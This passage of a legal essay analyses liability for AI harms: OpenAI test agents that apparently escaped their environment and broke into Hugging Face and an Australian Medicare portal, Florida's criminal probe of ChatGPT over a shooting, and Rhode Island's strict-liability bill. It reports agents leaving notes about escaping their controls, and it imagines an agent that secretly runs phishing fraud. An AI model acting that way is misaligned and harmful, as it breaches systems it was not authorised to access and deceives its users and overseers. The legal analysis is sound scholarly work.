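Hugging Face would next have to show that reasonable precautions would have prevented the break-in. OpenAI's statement about the alert would help, but an alert would have made a difference only if someone had acted on it, and the break-in began on a Saturday. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity behind the most serious alerts if they can't rule out a real problem within 30 minutes. Hugging Face would want to know what the procedure was in July.

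OpenAI might also argue that the agents' own decisions broke the chain of causation, but in California AB 316 should prevent that.

The type of loss may be a bigger obstacle than any of this. Hugging Face's known losses are mostly the cost of investigating, rebuilding machines and replacing credentials. In negligence cases, courts are reluctant to make defendants compensate strangers for purely financial losses. In 2019, for example, California's Supreme Court refused compensation to businesses near Los Angeles that had lost customers after a huge gas leak but suffered no property damage. Hugging Face could argue that the agents damaged its servers by altering what was on them, but courts have disagreed about whether corrupted data counts as property damage.

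The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act fits these losses much better because it defines loss to include the reasonable cost of responding to an intrusion and restoring systems. But a claimant has to prove a violation of the Act, which again requires intentional access, and the Act expressly excludes claims for negligently designed software. Hugging Face could have used the Act against a human tester. If it can't prove intent here, it may be left with a claim that doesn't require intent but may not cover its losses.

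### Dividing the bill

Several parties besides OpenAI contributed to the break-in. Hugging Face's systems had flaws that let a malicious dataset run code on its servers. The company has since improved its alerts so that serious ones reach someone within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests its response was slower before. Some of its users had also left their credentials exposed online.

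The agents also launched attacks from a program running on Modal, a cloud-computing company. According to Fortune (2026), Hugging Face later clarified that nobody had compromised Modal's own infrastructure, but a Modal customer had left a program open to the public without adequate security. A claim against Modal would be weak unless the company had known about the exposed program or had promised to check for such security problems. The customer is a more plausible defendant, but its carelessness would have been harmless if OpenAI's agents had stayed in the environment they were meant to stay in.

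Suppose the break-in cost Hugging Face $2 million, and a jury put 70 percent of the fault on OpenAI, 10 percent on Modal's customer and 20 percent on Hugging Face. California generally lets a victim collect all of its financial loss, minus its own share, from any one defendant. Hugging Face could therefore collect $1.6 million from OpenAI, which could then try to recover $200,000 from the customer. In a state where each defendant pays only its own share, OpenAI would owe $1.4 million.

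Hugging Face might not have lost that 20 percent if a human had broken in on purpose. Traditionally, a victim's carelessness does not reduce compensation for an intentional wrong, so a burglar owes the full amount even if the victim's lock was cheap. OpenAI's wrong, if it committed one, was negligence, so Hugging Face's own negligence reduces its compensation.

OpenAI both developed the model and ran the test, which makes liability simpler to assign. But in the British test of Claude Mythos 5, a victim could blame the government institute for the test conditions and Anthropic for the model's tendency to attack. The law professor Anat Lior told Axios that leading AI developers are often best placed to bear primary responsibility, but hosts and deployers may deserve a share when their choices contribute to harm.

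### Whose logs

A jury could divide fault sensibly only if it knew what each party had done. Hugging Face recorded more than 17,000 events during the intrusion, but it could not determine from them whose agents were attacking or what their operator knew. OpenAI holds most of the other evidence.

| What Hugging Face would have to show | Records that would help | Who has them |
|---|---|---|
| What the agents did to its systems | Server logs, list of stolen credentials, repair bills | Hugging Face |
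| That the agents were OpenAI's | Test activity matched to the times of the intrusion | OpenAI |
| What OpenAI knew beforehand | Reports from late May, the July incident file, messages between teams | OpenAI |
| Which precautions it left out, and why | Test settings, approvals, risk assessments | OpenAI |
| Whether anyone could have stopped the agents in time | Agents' written reasoning and notes, security alerts | OpenAI |

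Some of this evidence is easily lost. When OpenAI's staff rebuilt the internal service in early July, they wiped the agents' messages there, apparently without realising what the messages were. The agents' own transcripts may preserve much of the content. On 3 August, 15 state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its records (Mack 2026, *GOP AGs warn OpenAI's Altman to preserve records*), including the notes an agent had left itself about escaping its controls (Stan 2026, *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack*).

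Cohen and colleagues advise companies to document every decision to reduce safeguards before they make it, because a careful risk assessment can rebut a charge of recklessness. But a memo that identifies the danger of escape and then approves the test without monitoring could help prove recklessness, because it would show that the company knew the risk.

A victim may not know it has a claim. Two of the three organisations that Anthropic's models entered had not noticed, and the Australian government learned of the Medicare breach from OpenAI. If companies are not required to report such incidents, liability will depend partly on whether they choose to disclose them.

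### Investigations in America and a new offence in Australia

California's attorney general and Delaware's Department of Justice have both served OpenAI with investigative subpoenas that cover the Hugging Face break-in (Law360, *Calif. AG Latest To Subpoena OpenAI Over Hacking Risks*; Baker, 2026, *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*). A subpoena is a demand for information, not a charge or a lawsuit. As of August, according to Cohen and colleagues, no court had decided how to measure intent when an AI system, rather than a person, causes an intrusion.

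Hugging Face had complained to law enforcement before it knew who was responsible. After OpenAI came forward, it was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw the complaint, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said the company believed there was "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part, though a lack of malice would not be a defence to negligence.

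In Australia, OpenAI apologised for the Medicare breach and promised a local task force, as The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026) reports. The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, compared the portal to a yard with a fence that was not very high. He said the agent climbed over it although "it wasn't asked to", according to ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026).

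In November the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of an official review. One was to consider "mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). The government also plans an AI safety regulator that could penalise companies for failing to report cyber incidents quickly, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

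Another recommendation was to consider a "failure to prevent" offence. A company would commit it if an AI model it had developed engaged in harmful conduct and the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent the harm. Australia already has such an offence for foreign bribery, but it applies only when the company failed to stop a person from committing a crime. The suggested AI offence refers to "harmful conduct" instead, which avoids the problem that software cannot commit a crime. A prosecutor would have to prove roughly what a negligence claimant proves about precautions, but not compensable loss. That difference would matter in a case like the Medicare breach, where the data were not especially sensitive and the government has since published them.

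Several Australian experts had called for OpenAI to be prosecuted. But Australia's offence of unauthorised access to restricted data applies only if a person intended the access and knew it was unauthorised, so it has the same gap as American law. When a reporter asked Prime Minister Anthony Albanese whether OpenAI had escaped charges because it had not technically broken the law, he did not answer directly. His cybersecurity minister, Tony Burke, said nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded". A new offence would normally apply only to later conduct, so it would not cover the June breach.

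## Florida's criminal investigation of OpenAI

Florida prosecutors are trying to apply existing criminal law to a chatbot. On 21 April 2026 the state's attorney general, James Uthmeier, opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI over ChatGPT's exchanges with Phoenix Ikner, who is awaiting trial for a shooting at Florida State University in April 2025 that killed two people and wounded six. Prosecutors had read the chat logs and believed that ChatGPT had advised him on the attack. "If ChatGPT were a person, it would be facing charges for murder", Uthmeier said in his office's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT* (2026).

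This applies the as-if-human test to the most serious of crimes. Uthmeier accepts that ChatGPT is not a person and that his office is in "uncharted territory", according to Jacksonville Today's *Attorney general investigates ChatGPT in FSU shooting* (2026). The investigation is meant to find out whether OpenAI or any of its employees is guilty.

Uthmeier's office subpoenaed OpenAI's policies and internal training materials from March 2024 to April 2026 on users who threaten to harm themselves or others, and on reporting crimes to the police. It also demanded organisation charts, a list of everyone who worked on ChatGPT, and the company's public statements about the shooting. The published list of demands doesn't mention safety tests of the model. The prosecutors seem to be looking mainly for people who knew of a danger. Uthmeier told reporters that he wanted to learn "who knew what, designed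 what, or should have done what", according to Michigan Public's *Florida AG launches criminal investigation into ChatGPT over FSU shooting*.

OpenAI denies responsibility. Its spokeswoman said that ChatGPT gave factual answers that anyone could find in public sources and did not encourage anything illegal. She also said that after the shooting, OpenAI identified an account it believed to be Ikner's and told the police about it, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Florida attorney general alleges ChatGPT advised FSU campus shooter* (2026).

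Uthmeier later widened the investigation to cover the killing of two University of South Florida students in April 2026, because the man accused of stabbing them had also asked ChatGPT questions. The investigation was still open in September, and Florida had announced no charges against OpenAI. Ikner's trial will not start until June 2027, according to Chaney (2026) in *Campus community waiting for closure after another FSU shooting trial delay*.

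Florida has also sued OpenAI in a civil case, which doesn't require proof that anyone intended a crime. The suit, filed in June, accuses the company of misrepresenting ChatGPT's safety and of negligence in designing and selling it. On 28 September Uthmeier asked for a temporary injunction to halt development of OpenAI's models, citing the Hugging Face break-in among other incidents (Walker and Lotz, 2026, *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development*).

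### Helping a murderer without knowing it

Uthmeier relies on a Florida statute, *Principal in first degree* (Florida Senate, 2024), under which anyone who "aids, abets, counsels, hires, or otherwise procures" a crime is as guilty as the person who carries it out. According to Law360's *Fla. Probes OpenAI Over Alleged ChatGPT FSU Shooting Role*, he said that a human in the chatbot's place would be "a principal in first-degree murder".

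Florida judges give juries a standard instruction that is much narrower than the word "counsels", which on its own might seem to cover any advice that turned out to help a killer. As quoted in the Florida First District Court of Appeal's *Orinthid Jabbar Hayes v. State of Florida* (2013), the instruction requires that the defendant had "a conscious intent that the criminal act be done" and did or said something that was meant to help or encourage the crime, and that did so. Another Florida court held in *Hanks v. State*, a 2010 case quoted in *Principal Theory*, a defence law firm's guide, that a judge should not give the jury the instruction if there is no evidence of this intent.

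Suppose a stranger asks a campus librarian when the student union is busiest. She tells him, and he later attacks it. She has helped a murderer, but she is not guilty of anything, because she had no idea what he was planning and did not want it to happen. A person who gave all of ChatGPT's answers with no idea what Ikner was planning would also be innocent, so Uthmeier's statement is true only of a person who understood the plan.

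Even understanding might not be enough to make a helper guilty. If the stranger had told the librarian his plan and she had answered anyway, a jury would probably infer that she wanted to help, though she might insist that she didn't care either way. American courts have long disagreed about whether someone who knowingly helps a criminal but is indifferent to the crime is guilty of it. In *People v. Lauria* (1967), a conspiracy case about an answering service used by prostitutes, a California court thought that a supplier's knowledge could be enough to infer intent if the crime was serious. Florida's phrase "conscious intent" seems to require more than indifference, but few jurors would give the benefit of the doubt to someone who had knowingly advised a gunman.

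The chat logs matter because they show what a human reader would have understood, and when. According to WUFT's *Florida pushes into 'uncharted' legal territory with OpenAI probe* (2026), the authorities say that shortly before the attack Ikner asked about past school shootings, the media attention they attract and a shooting at his own university. Those questions are more incriminating than anything the librarian heard.

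| Fact | Points to an innocent helper | Points to a guilty one |
|---|---|---|
| When the alarming questions came | After the useful answers | Before them |
| How the questions were spread out | Over many separate conversations | In one conversation |
| What reason the user gave | A novel, a news story or none | An attack he was planning |
| Tone of the answers | Neutral facts | Approval, or suggestions he had not asked for |
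| What followed an alarming question | A refusal or an attempt to dissuade him | More help |

More than 200 AI messages are in evidence in Ikner's case. One person who had read them all would find it hard to plead ignorance, but 200 clerks who had each answered one question might all be innocent. The as-if-human test doesn't determine whether to compare the model to the one person or to the 200 clerks. The better comparison probably depends on what text the model had access to when it wrote each answer, which can vary with the user's settings and the length of the conversation.

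OpenAI's point about public sources is weaker than it sounds. A man who looks up a train timetable for a friend, knowing that the friend is on his way to kill someone, has helped him even though the timetable is public. But an innocent explanation is more likely when the information is public, since people ask for such facts all the time.

It also matters for free speech, because the American constitution protects most publication of facts. In 1997 a federal appeals court let the families of murder victims sue the publisher of a manual for contract killers, but the publisher had conceded for the purposes of that case that it intended to help criminals. OpenAI has made no such concession. Eugene Volokh, a free speech expert, thinks Uthmeier would struggle to establish criminal liability, according to WUFT.

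### How a company commits a crime

A company can form an intention only through people. American courts long doubted that it could commit a crime that required one. In *New York Central and Hudson River Railroad Company v. United States* (1909), the U.S. Supreme Court accepted that it could. A railway and its assistant traffic manager, Fred Pomeroy, had been convicted because the railway paid illegal rebates to a sugar company. The railway objected that a fine would punish its innocent shareholders. The Court upheld the conviction, reasoning that Congress could treat Pomeroy's acts and intentions as the railway's own, since setting rates was his job.

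Federal courts still apply this rule to crimes that employees commit in the course of their jobs and at least partly for the company's benefit, often even if the company had forbidden the conduct. Hasnas (2010), in *The Discordance of New York Central Jazz*, calls the rule a serious mistake, arguing that criminal law should not punish anyone for another's guilt. For most serious crimes, the Model Penal Code holds a company liable only if its board or a senior manager took part in the offence or recklessly tolerated it. The 1909 case concerned a federal statute, so Florida's courts need not follow it when applying the state's criminal law.

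Companies can also be guilty of killing people. BP pleaded guilty to manslaughter after the 2010 explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig, which killed 11 workers. But BP admitted that two of its supervisors had been negligent, so a court could attribute their fault to the company. Prothom Alo's *Can ChatGPT be charged in a murder?* (2026) points out that the prosecutions of Volkswagen, Pfizer and Purdue Pharma also involved people whose fault could be attributed to the company.

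If OpenAI had paid a person to answer Ikner, and that person had knowingly helped him, prosecutors could have charged the employee first and then considered the company. Because ChatGPT answered him instead, there may be nobody whose guilt they can attribute to OpenAI. The Hugging Face break-in raised the same problem of missing intent, although in this case a human committed the main crime.

### Three ways to reach OpenAI

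One proposal is to treat the AI as an employee. ChatGPT owes no legal duties, so this would require new law, which O'Keefe's idea of actual duties for AI would supply. A prosecutor would still have to show that ChatGPT had the equivalent of a conscious intent that people should die, using one of the disputed methods for inferring an AI's mental state. A model that tries to help everyone may have had no such intent. The employee rule would also be very harsh for a company of this size. If a chatbot has 500 million conversations a day and gives criminal help in one out of a billion, it is more reliable than any human workforce, but its maker would still be guilty of about 180 crimes a year, however careful it had been.

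Prosecutors could instead combine what different OpenAI employees knew. In 1987 a federal appeals court upheld the conviction of the Bank of New England for failing to report large cash withdrawals. The trial judge had told the jury that it could add together what different employees knew. If one clerk knew the reporting rule and another knew about the withdrawals, the bank was treated as knowing both.

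Pooling employees' knowledge would help Florida if, for example, one employee had read Ikner's alarming questions and another knew that the model would answer his practical ones. But OpenAI says it identified the account only after the shooting, and if no employee had read the messages before then, there is no knowledge about Ikner to pool. A court could treat the stored messages as company knowledge, but OpenAI would then "know" everything its users had ever typed. Courts have also mostly refused to find intent by combining several people's innocent knowledge, and Florida's rule on helping a crime requires intent.

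The remaining possibility is that the company itself was reckless, meaning that people at OpenAI consciously ignored a serious risk that ChatGPT would help someone kill. In *Florida Weighs Criminal Liability For Developers*, Ramsden (2026) interprets the subpoena as a search for evidence of this. She compares it to a civil case in which a New Mexico jury found Meta liable on evidence that the company knew its platforms were harming children and kept the design choices responsible despite repeated warnings. Matthew Tokson, a law professor, told the news agency AFP that a case against OpenAI would be difficult in practice without internal documents showing that the company had recognised the risks.

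This approach blames people for their own decisions, so it doesn't depend on any theory of ChatGPT's intent. But it probably would not lead to a murder conviction. The experts AFP consulted thought recklessness or negligence was the most plausible basis for charges, and said such offences are often misdemeanours. Manslaughter, a felony in Florida, might also fit, because it includes killing someone through "culpable negligence", which the state's courts define as something close to recklessness.

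To prove manslaughter, the prosecutor would have to show that OpenAI's conduct caused the deaths. That would be difficult because a gunman's deliberate decision to shoot usually breaks the chain of causation from anyone who was merely careless. If the gunman could have found the same facts elsewhere in a minute, the chatbot's answers may have made no difference. The prosecutor would also have to show that OpenAI knew of the risk and that the risk was unjustifiable. OpenAI surely knew that a few of its hundreds of millions of users were dangerous, as carmakers know about some drivers, but that general knowledge would not be enough. The prosecutor would need to identify a specific weakness that OpenAI could have fixed at a reasonable cost.

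Monitoring users for signs of crime also reduces their privacy, and Volokh asks how far people want AI tools to monitor them and guess whether they are planning crimes. OpenAI already does some of this. After an attack in British Columbia killed eight people in February 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's systems had flagged the alleged attacker's account months earlier. Some employees had been worried enough to consider telling the police, but the company decided not to. A prosecutor needs evidence of this sort of human decision. However, the attack happened ten months after the Florida State shooting, so the case is poor evidence of what OpenAI knew during Ikner's chats.

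The University of South Florida killings may therefore give Uthmeier a better case. By April 2026, OpenAI had known for about a year that a man accused of a mass shooting had consulted ChatGPT, and it also knew about the Canadian attack. If it had left an obvious weakness in place, it would have difficulty arguing that nobody had imagined the danger.

In a federal civil case, OpenAI is making the related arguments that it could not have known what the Florida State gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. If a civil court accepts that OpenAI could not have known, a criminal conviction for consciously ignoring the danger would be very unlikely.

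Uthmeier seems to see the limits of the existing law. In September he proposed criminal penalties for companies whose chatbots "engage in crimes" (Espy, 2026, *Florida AG proposes criminal penalties for AI companies over chatbot crimes*). Such a statute could fill the gap directly, but if prosecutors didn't have to prove that the company was at fault, OpenAI could be guilty of a crime even if it had taken every reasonable precaution. Brandon Garrett, a law professor who spoke to AFP, would prefer regulation to prosecutions.

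### Whether a court could punish the AI

Uthmeier wants to punish people or a company for what ChatGPT did. In *Punishing Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Ryan Abbott, who proposed AI legal neutrality, and the legal philosopher Alex Sarch ask whether the state could convict the AI itself. They conclude that it could do so without contradiction, but that it should not.

They argue for it only in cases of what they call "Hard AI Crime", where an AI does something that would be criminal for a human and no identifiable person is criminally to blame. Suppose two expert programmers each write part of a driverless car's software. Their contributions interact in a way nobody could reasonably have foreseen, and the car starts deliberately hitting people in striped shirts. Neither programmer has committed a crime, but the deaths look like more than an accident.

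Most crimes involving AI are not Hard AI Crimes. If a thief builds a program to steal bank details, the thief is guilty because the program is only a tool. The Florida State shooting is not a clear example of Hard AI Crime either, because the state can convict Ikner of murder if he did it, and only ChatGPT's alleged help might go unpunished.

Abbott and Sarch judge the punishment of an AI by the test that legal theorists usually apply to the punishment of people. The punishment must do some good, such as preventing crime or expressing society's condemnation. It must also not be unjust, and there must be no better alternative.

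Prison prevents crime partly by keeping the offender away from victims, and a court could do much the same by ordering a developer to switch off or retrain a model. But a regulator can do this without a conviction, as California's regulator did when it barred Waymo from freeways. A conviction might also come too late. OpenAI has released newer models since April 2025, so a court that convicted the model in use then might, in 2028, switch off a model that hardly anyone used.

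Deterrence is more promising, because convicting a chatbot might lead its developer to behave better, though it presumably would not deter other chatbots. If a court could switch off a model that had cost a billion dollars to train, developers would have a strong reason to test their models before release, even where prosecutors could not prove any individual's guilt. But a fine on the developer would have the same effect, which weakens the argument.

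Condemnation is harder to replace with a fine. When a court convicts someone, it declares publicly that the victims were wronged and not just unlucky, and in a case like that of the striped shirts there is no human to convict. In Florida, though, the victims' families can hear that declaration at Ikner's trial. Condemning a chatbot as well might add little, and could distract from what people at OpenAI did or failed to do.

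Abbott and Sarch answer the usual objection, that a machine cannot have a guilty mind, by comparing AI to a company. A company doesn't have a guilty mind either, but courts convict it by attributing its employees' states of mind to it. Some minor offences require no guilty mind. Abbott and Sarch take legal culpability to mean showing too little regard for interests that the law protects, and they think legislators can design that concept to serve practical ends. They don't claim that AI is morally responsible in the way a person is.

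A related objection is that it is unjust to punish the innocent, or the guilty more than they deserve, even if this would make everyone else safer. If ChatGPT deserves no punishment, any punishment is excessive. Abbott and Sarch think this limit need not rule out punishing AI. That seems right for present purposes, since the main reason not to punish an innocent man is the harm to him, and nobody has shown that switching off a chatbot wrongs it. The harm to people who own or depend on the model is a more serious concern. Like the railway's shareholders in 1909, a small business that loses the software it runs on has done nothing wrong.

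Abbott and Sarch reject punishing AI mainly because of its drawbacks. It would harm bystanders and require radical changes to criminal law, and it might blur the idea of guilt. It might also lead to what they call "rights creep", where treating an AI as a defendant encourages people to treat it as a person in other ways. They would rather make modest changes to the criminal laws that apply to people, and perhaps expand civil liability. The "failure to prevent" offence that the Australian review suggested is a modest change of this sort, since it would punish a company for what it neglected to do.

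Other scholars are more open to convicting AI. Gabriel Hallevy, a legal scholar whom Abbott and Sarch quote, argued in 2010 that if an AI meets every element of an offence, including the mental one, there is no reason not to convict it. He sees no important legal difference between convicting an AI and convicting a company. Ying Hu made a more careful case in *Robot Criminals* (2019). She would hold a robot criminally liable only if it can make significant moral decisions, can communicate them to humans, and is allowed to act without immediate human supervision. In her view, a robot that follows its own moral rules acts intentionally, much as a company does when it follows its internal decision procedures. Punishment could then include any measures that would make the robot offend less.

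Hu's argument is a good answer to anyone who thinks punishing an AI is a confusion, like hitting a computer when it crashes. It is less effective against Abbott and Sarch, who already agree that the idea is coherent. The comparison with companies also leaves out that fining a company works because the fine costs its owners money and its managers can change what it does. An AI's only owner in this sense is the company that runs it, and a court can already fine that company if prosecutors prove it guilty.

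Hu's theory would not make it easy to convict ChatGPT either. ChatGPT may come close to meeting her conditions, because it can discuss moral questions and explain a refusal, and it answers most users without human monitoring. But a Florida prosecutor would have to prove that it gave its answers in order to help someone commit murder, and not just because a user had asked.

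## Rhode Island's bill: liability when a human would have been liable

Florida's prosecutors have to find somebody at OpenAI who committed a crime. A Rhode Island bill would have let victims sue an AI developer for compensation without showing that anyone there was at fault, if the AI did something that would have been wrongful for a human. Representative Lauren Carson and several colleagues introduced it as H 5224 in January 2025 and again, with important changes, as H 8052 in February 2026. It failed both times, but it is a rare attempt to use the as-if-human test to decide who must compensate victims.

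### Strict for the developer, but not for the AI

The later version, the Rhode Island General Assembly's *An Act Relating to Courts and Civil Procedure* (2026), would make a developer liable for an injury "regardless of the degree of care" it had taken. This would apply only if the AI caused the injury through conduct that, "if undertaken by an adult human of sound mind", would be negligence, a crime or an intentional tort such as fraud or battery, and if neither the user nor any company that modified the AI intended that conduct or negligently caused it. Both versions leave out defamation, so the bill would not have helped someone like Robby Starbuck, who is suing Google over its AI's false statements.

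The bill makes the developer strictly liable, but only if the AI's conduct falls below a human standard. If a driverless car hits a child whom no careful driver could have avoided, the developer is not liable under the bill. This resembles an employer's vicarious liability for an employee's wrong, with a hypothetical human in place of the employee.

The bill also makes the unusual choice of holding the developer liable when the AI's user is innocent, even though the user is the nearest equivalent to an employer. This is a little like suing the business school that trained a dishonest salesman, but a developer can usually change how all the copies of its model behave, while a business school has no control over its graduates.

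### A fraud that nobody asked for

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, helped design the Senate's version of the 2025 bill. In *The Case for AI Liability*, Weil (2025) imagines a user who tells an AI agent to start a profitable internet business. The agent decides the easiest way is to send phishing emails and steal people's identities, and it hides this so well that a careful user would not notice. Suppose one of the victims is a retired teacher who loses $40,000.

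To prove fraud, she would normally have to show that the sender knew the emails were false. Under the bill, if the jury finds that a human who did the same thing in similar circumstances would have known, it must presume that the agent knew too. The developer can rebut this presumption, but it has to persuade the jury, and it cannot argue that AI systems are incapable of having mental states. In a less blatant case, the developer might show that a supplier had given the agent false information and that the agent had passed it on. The presumption covers only torts, though the bill's main rule also mentions crimes. This limit probably matters little, because fraud, theft and assault all have equivalents in tort law.

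She would also have to prove that the user was innocent, according to Weil. This could be harder than proving the fraud, because she has never met the user and doesn't have his instructions to the agent. If he had told it to make money by any means necessary, the developer would say that he was negligent. She might then have to sue a user with no money. Making the developer prove that the user was at fault would have suited the bill's purpose better.

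If she succeeds, the developer owes her the $40,000 even if it tested its model thoroughly. Under current law, she would have to identify a precaution that the developer should have taken and that would have prevented the fraud. She would still have to do this under California's AB 316, which only removes a defence.

### A competent mistake and a disappointing product

Now suppose a hospital's AI system reads a scan and misses a faint tumour that a competent radiologist could easily have missed. A human who made this mistake would not have been negligent, so the patient has no claim under the bill. The bill also gives developers a defence if they prove that the AI met the standard of care for humans who perform the same function. This mostly repeats the main rule, but puts the burden of proof on the developer.

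If the system had instead missed a tumour the size of a golf ball because the scan was upside down, the developer would have to pay, even if the system had read the previous million scans better than any radiologist. Ryan Abbott's scheme, unlike the bill, uses a machine's average record to decide whether the negligence standard applies to it at all.

Another defence covers what the bill calls a "capabilities failure", where the AI performs worse than its user intended or expected, but a human who did the same would not have committed a wrong. For example, a factory might install an AI system to watch its security cameras and raise the alarm within ten seconds of the first smoke. If the system takes a minute and the fire spreads to the house next door, the developer would owe the neighbour nothing under the bill, as long as a careful guard watching the same 40 screens would have taken at least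 that long.

In the 2026 version, both defences are "absolute" and also apply to claims under the common law and existing statutes. This could have left some victims worse off than they are now. Suppose the developer of the hospital's system had skipped a cheap test that would have enabled the system to spot faint tumours. Today the patient could argue that skipping the test was negligent. Under the 2026 bill, the developer could defeat that claim by proving that the system did as well as a competent radiologist. Victims could then hold developers only to the human standard, even after machines become much better than people.

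The defences might also have protected nobody, because they refer to a "covered model", a term the 2026 bill uses but does not define. A court would probably read the term to mean any AI system, but the patient's lawyer could argue otherwise.

### What changed between the two versions

The term came from the earlier text, the Rhode Island General Assembly's *An Act Relating to Courts and Civil Procedure* (2025). That version applied only to models whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations and cost over $100 million, and to some modified versions of them. Only people who did not use the model could sue. Weil had argued that users can switch to a competitor if a product harms them, while non-users can't put that pressure on the company. The 2026 version dropped both limits, so it covered models of any size and let users sue too.

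The 2026 bill also has a clearly better test for the user's innocence. The 2025 bill did not make the developer liable if the user "could have reasonably anticipated" the AI's conduct. Suppose the hospital knows that its system makes an inexcusable mistake in one scan out of 10,000, but uses it because its doctors make such mistakes in one out of 2,000. The hospital could have anticipated the mistake, so the developer would not be liable under the 2025 bill. But the hospital would probably not be liable either, because choosing the safer option is not negligent. More cases would have fallen into this gap as users came to expect AI misbehaviour. The 2026 bill closes it, because the test is only whether the user was negligent or intended the conduct.

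Neither version deals well with a developer that uses its own model. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI was both the developer and the user. Under a law like the 2026 bill, OpenAI could try to escape strict liability by showing that it had been a negligent user. This might save it money, since ordinary negligence law may not cover Hugging Face's losses. A court might refuse to let a company benefit from its own carelessness, but the drafters could have ruled out this defense by adding one sentence.

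### The case for the bill and the objections to it

The sponsors said the bill was about accidents. Senator Victoria Gu, who introduced the Senate version, asked who is responsible when an AI system causes harm that its user never intended, according to the Rhode Island General Assembly's *Sen. Gu, Rep. Carson introduce bill to set liability standards for AI* (2025). Representative Carson wanted a minimum standard of responsibility in place before AI spread further into cars, finance and health care.

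*Testimony of Professor Gabriel Weil Regarding House Bill No. 5224* (Weil, 2025) explains why negligence law is not enough. If an SUV driver hits a pedestrian, courts ask whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding, but not whether the trip was worth the risk or whether the driver should have bought a lighter car. Similarly, Weil expects courts to ask whether an AI developer used established safety techniques, but not whether it should have released the model at all. If those techniques are inadequate, a developer can use all of them and release a dangerous system without being negligent. American product liability may not cover such cases, because it applies only to commercial sellers of products and its test for a defective design is close to negligence.

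Strict liability gives developers an incentive to invest in safety, because a developer that must pay for every fraud saves money on each one it prevents. TechNet (2026), a trade association of technology companies, wrongly told legislators that strict liability would remove that incentive. The bill does remove the reward for precautions that fail, which is hard on a small company that one large judgment could bankrupt.

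TechNet also said that strict liability is usually reserved for inherently dangerous activities. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* accepts this but argues that building the most advanced AI is such an activity, like keeping wild animals or blasting with dynamite. Strict liability of that kind would be considerably harsher than the Rhode Island bill, since people who keep tigers can be liable even if the tiger did nothing that would be wrongful for a human.

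Another complaint is that developers cannot see what happens to their models. The Rhode Island Business Coalition (2026) argued that whoever controls a step in an AI system's development should be responsible for that step, and that deployers often understand the risks of a particular use best. The bill partly addresses this already, because it does not make the developer liable if a deployer's negligence caused the AI's conduct. It does make the developer liable when everyone downstream was careful. In that case someone innocent has to bear the loss, and the developer has much more influence than the retired teacher over whether its model commits fraud. But a developer may not know that a careful customer has connected its model to a furnace, and so cannot price the risk.

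The objection is stronger for open models, which anyone can download and modify. TechNet's Gilrein (2025) warned that the first bill would make it impossible to release large models openly, because developers cannot account for later misuse. That warning was wrong about deliberate misuse, which both versions exclude. TechNet argued more convincingly in its 2026 letter that a developer who wasn't negligent might still have to pay after a stranger modified its model. The bill's text has no exception for this. A developer who gives a model away can't monitor it, recall it or charge for the risk.

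The 2026 version made this problem worse by dropping the $100 million size threshold, which Gilrein had called arbitrary. The Business Coalition mentioned two Brown University students, whose start-up uses AI to improve medical billing, as an example of local innovation. The threshold would have excluded them from the bill. Without it, if they adapted an existing model by training it further, they would count as a developer and face the same strict liability as OpenAI.

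TechNet's remaining objections are weaker. It said that AI systems have no intent or knowledge, but the presumption works whether or not they do. It also said that there is no human standard of care for a general-purpose model. The bill needs a standard only for the function the model was performing at the time, although, as Cullen O'Keefe points out, agents will do some things that no human could. Finally, TechNet said that tracing an injury to a particular development decision is exceptionally difficult. Negligence law usually requires this, whereas the bill would require only that the AI's conduct caused the injury, so the difficulty is an argument for the bill.

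Another worry is that each state would make its own rules. AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (2025) argues that judges and state legislators lack the tools to make liability consistent and fair. Weil replied that strict liability avoids the problem because it gives companies no list of state requirements to comply with. That reply is too optimistic, because even Rhode Island's own two versions covered different developers and different victims, and the laws of fifty states could easily differ in the same ways.

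The bills never reached a vote in either chamber. A House committee recommended "further study" of H 5224 on 11 February 2025 (FastDemocracy, *HB 5224*, 2025), and a Senate committee did the same for its companion in March (BillTrack50, 2025). H 8052, which had no Senate companion, received the same recommendation on 26 March 2026 (BillTrack50, *RI H8052*, 2026). Castro (2026), in *What Rhode Island lawmakers did — and didn’t do — on AI, crypto*, reports that legislators instead passed laws on specific uses of AI, such as companion chatbots and mental health treatment.

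### Whether lawsuits can make AI safe

Some critics doubt that lawsuits are a good way to govern AI under any liability rule. Dean Ball (2025) argues in *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* that liability gives companies only a weak incentive to prevent catastrophes, because managers tend to ignore such extreme costs. Bankruptcy weakens the incentive further. If a developer worth $50 billion causes $1 trillion of harm, it can pay for at most 5 percent of the harm, so it has too little reason to prevent the disaster even if its managers calculate perfectly. The Rhode Island bill does not address this problem, because it does not require developers to carry insurance.

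For ordinary harms, Ball compares lawsuits to a casino in which only the luckiest win large payments. He suggests that AI systems could negotiate contracts between developers and business customers that set out who pays for what, in return for protection from tort claims. But the defrauded teacher has no contract with anyone. Ball says the contracts could provide for third parties, but the companies negotiating them would have little reason to be generous unless the law required it.

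*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that private bodies under government supervision certify developers that choose to take part. Certified developers would be protected from tort liability when customers misuse their models. A state could adopt both this protection and the Rhode Island bill, because the bill covers cases where the user did nothing wrong.

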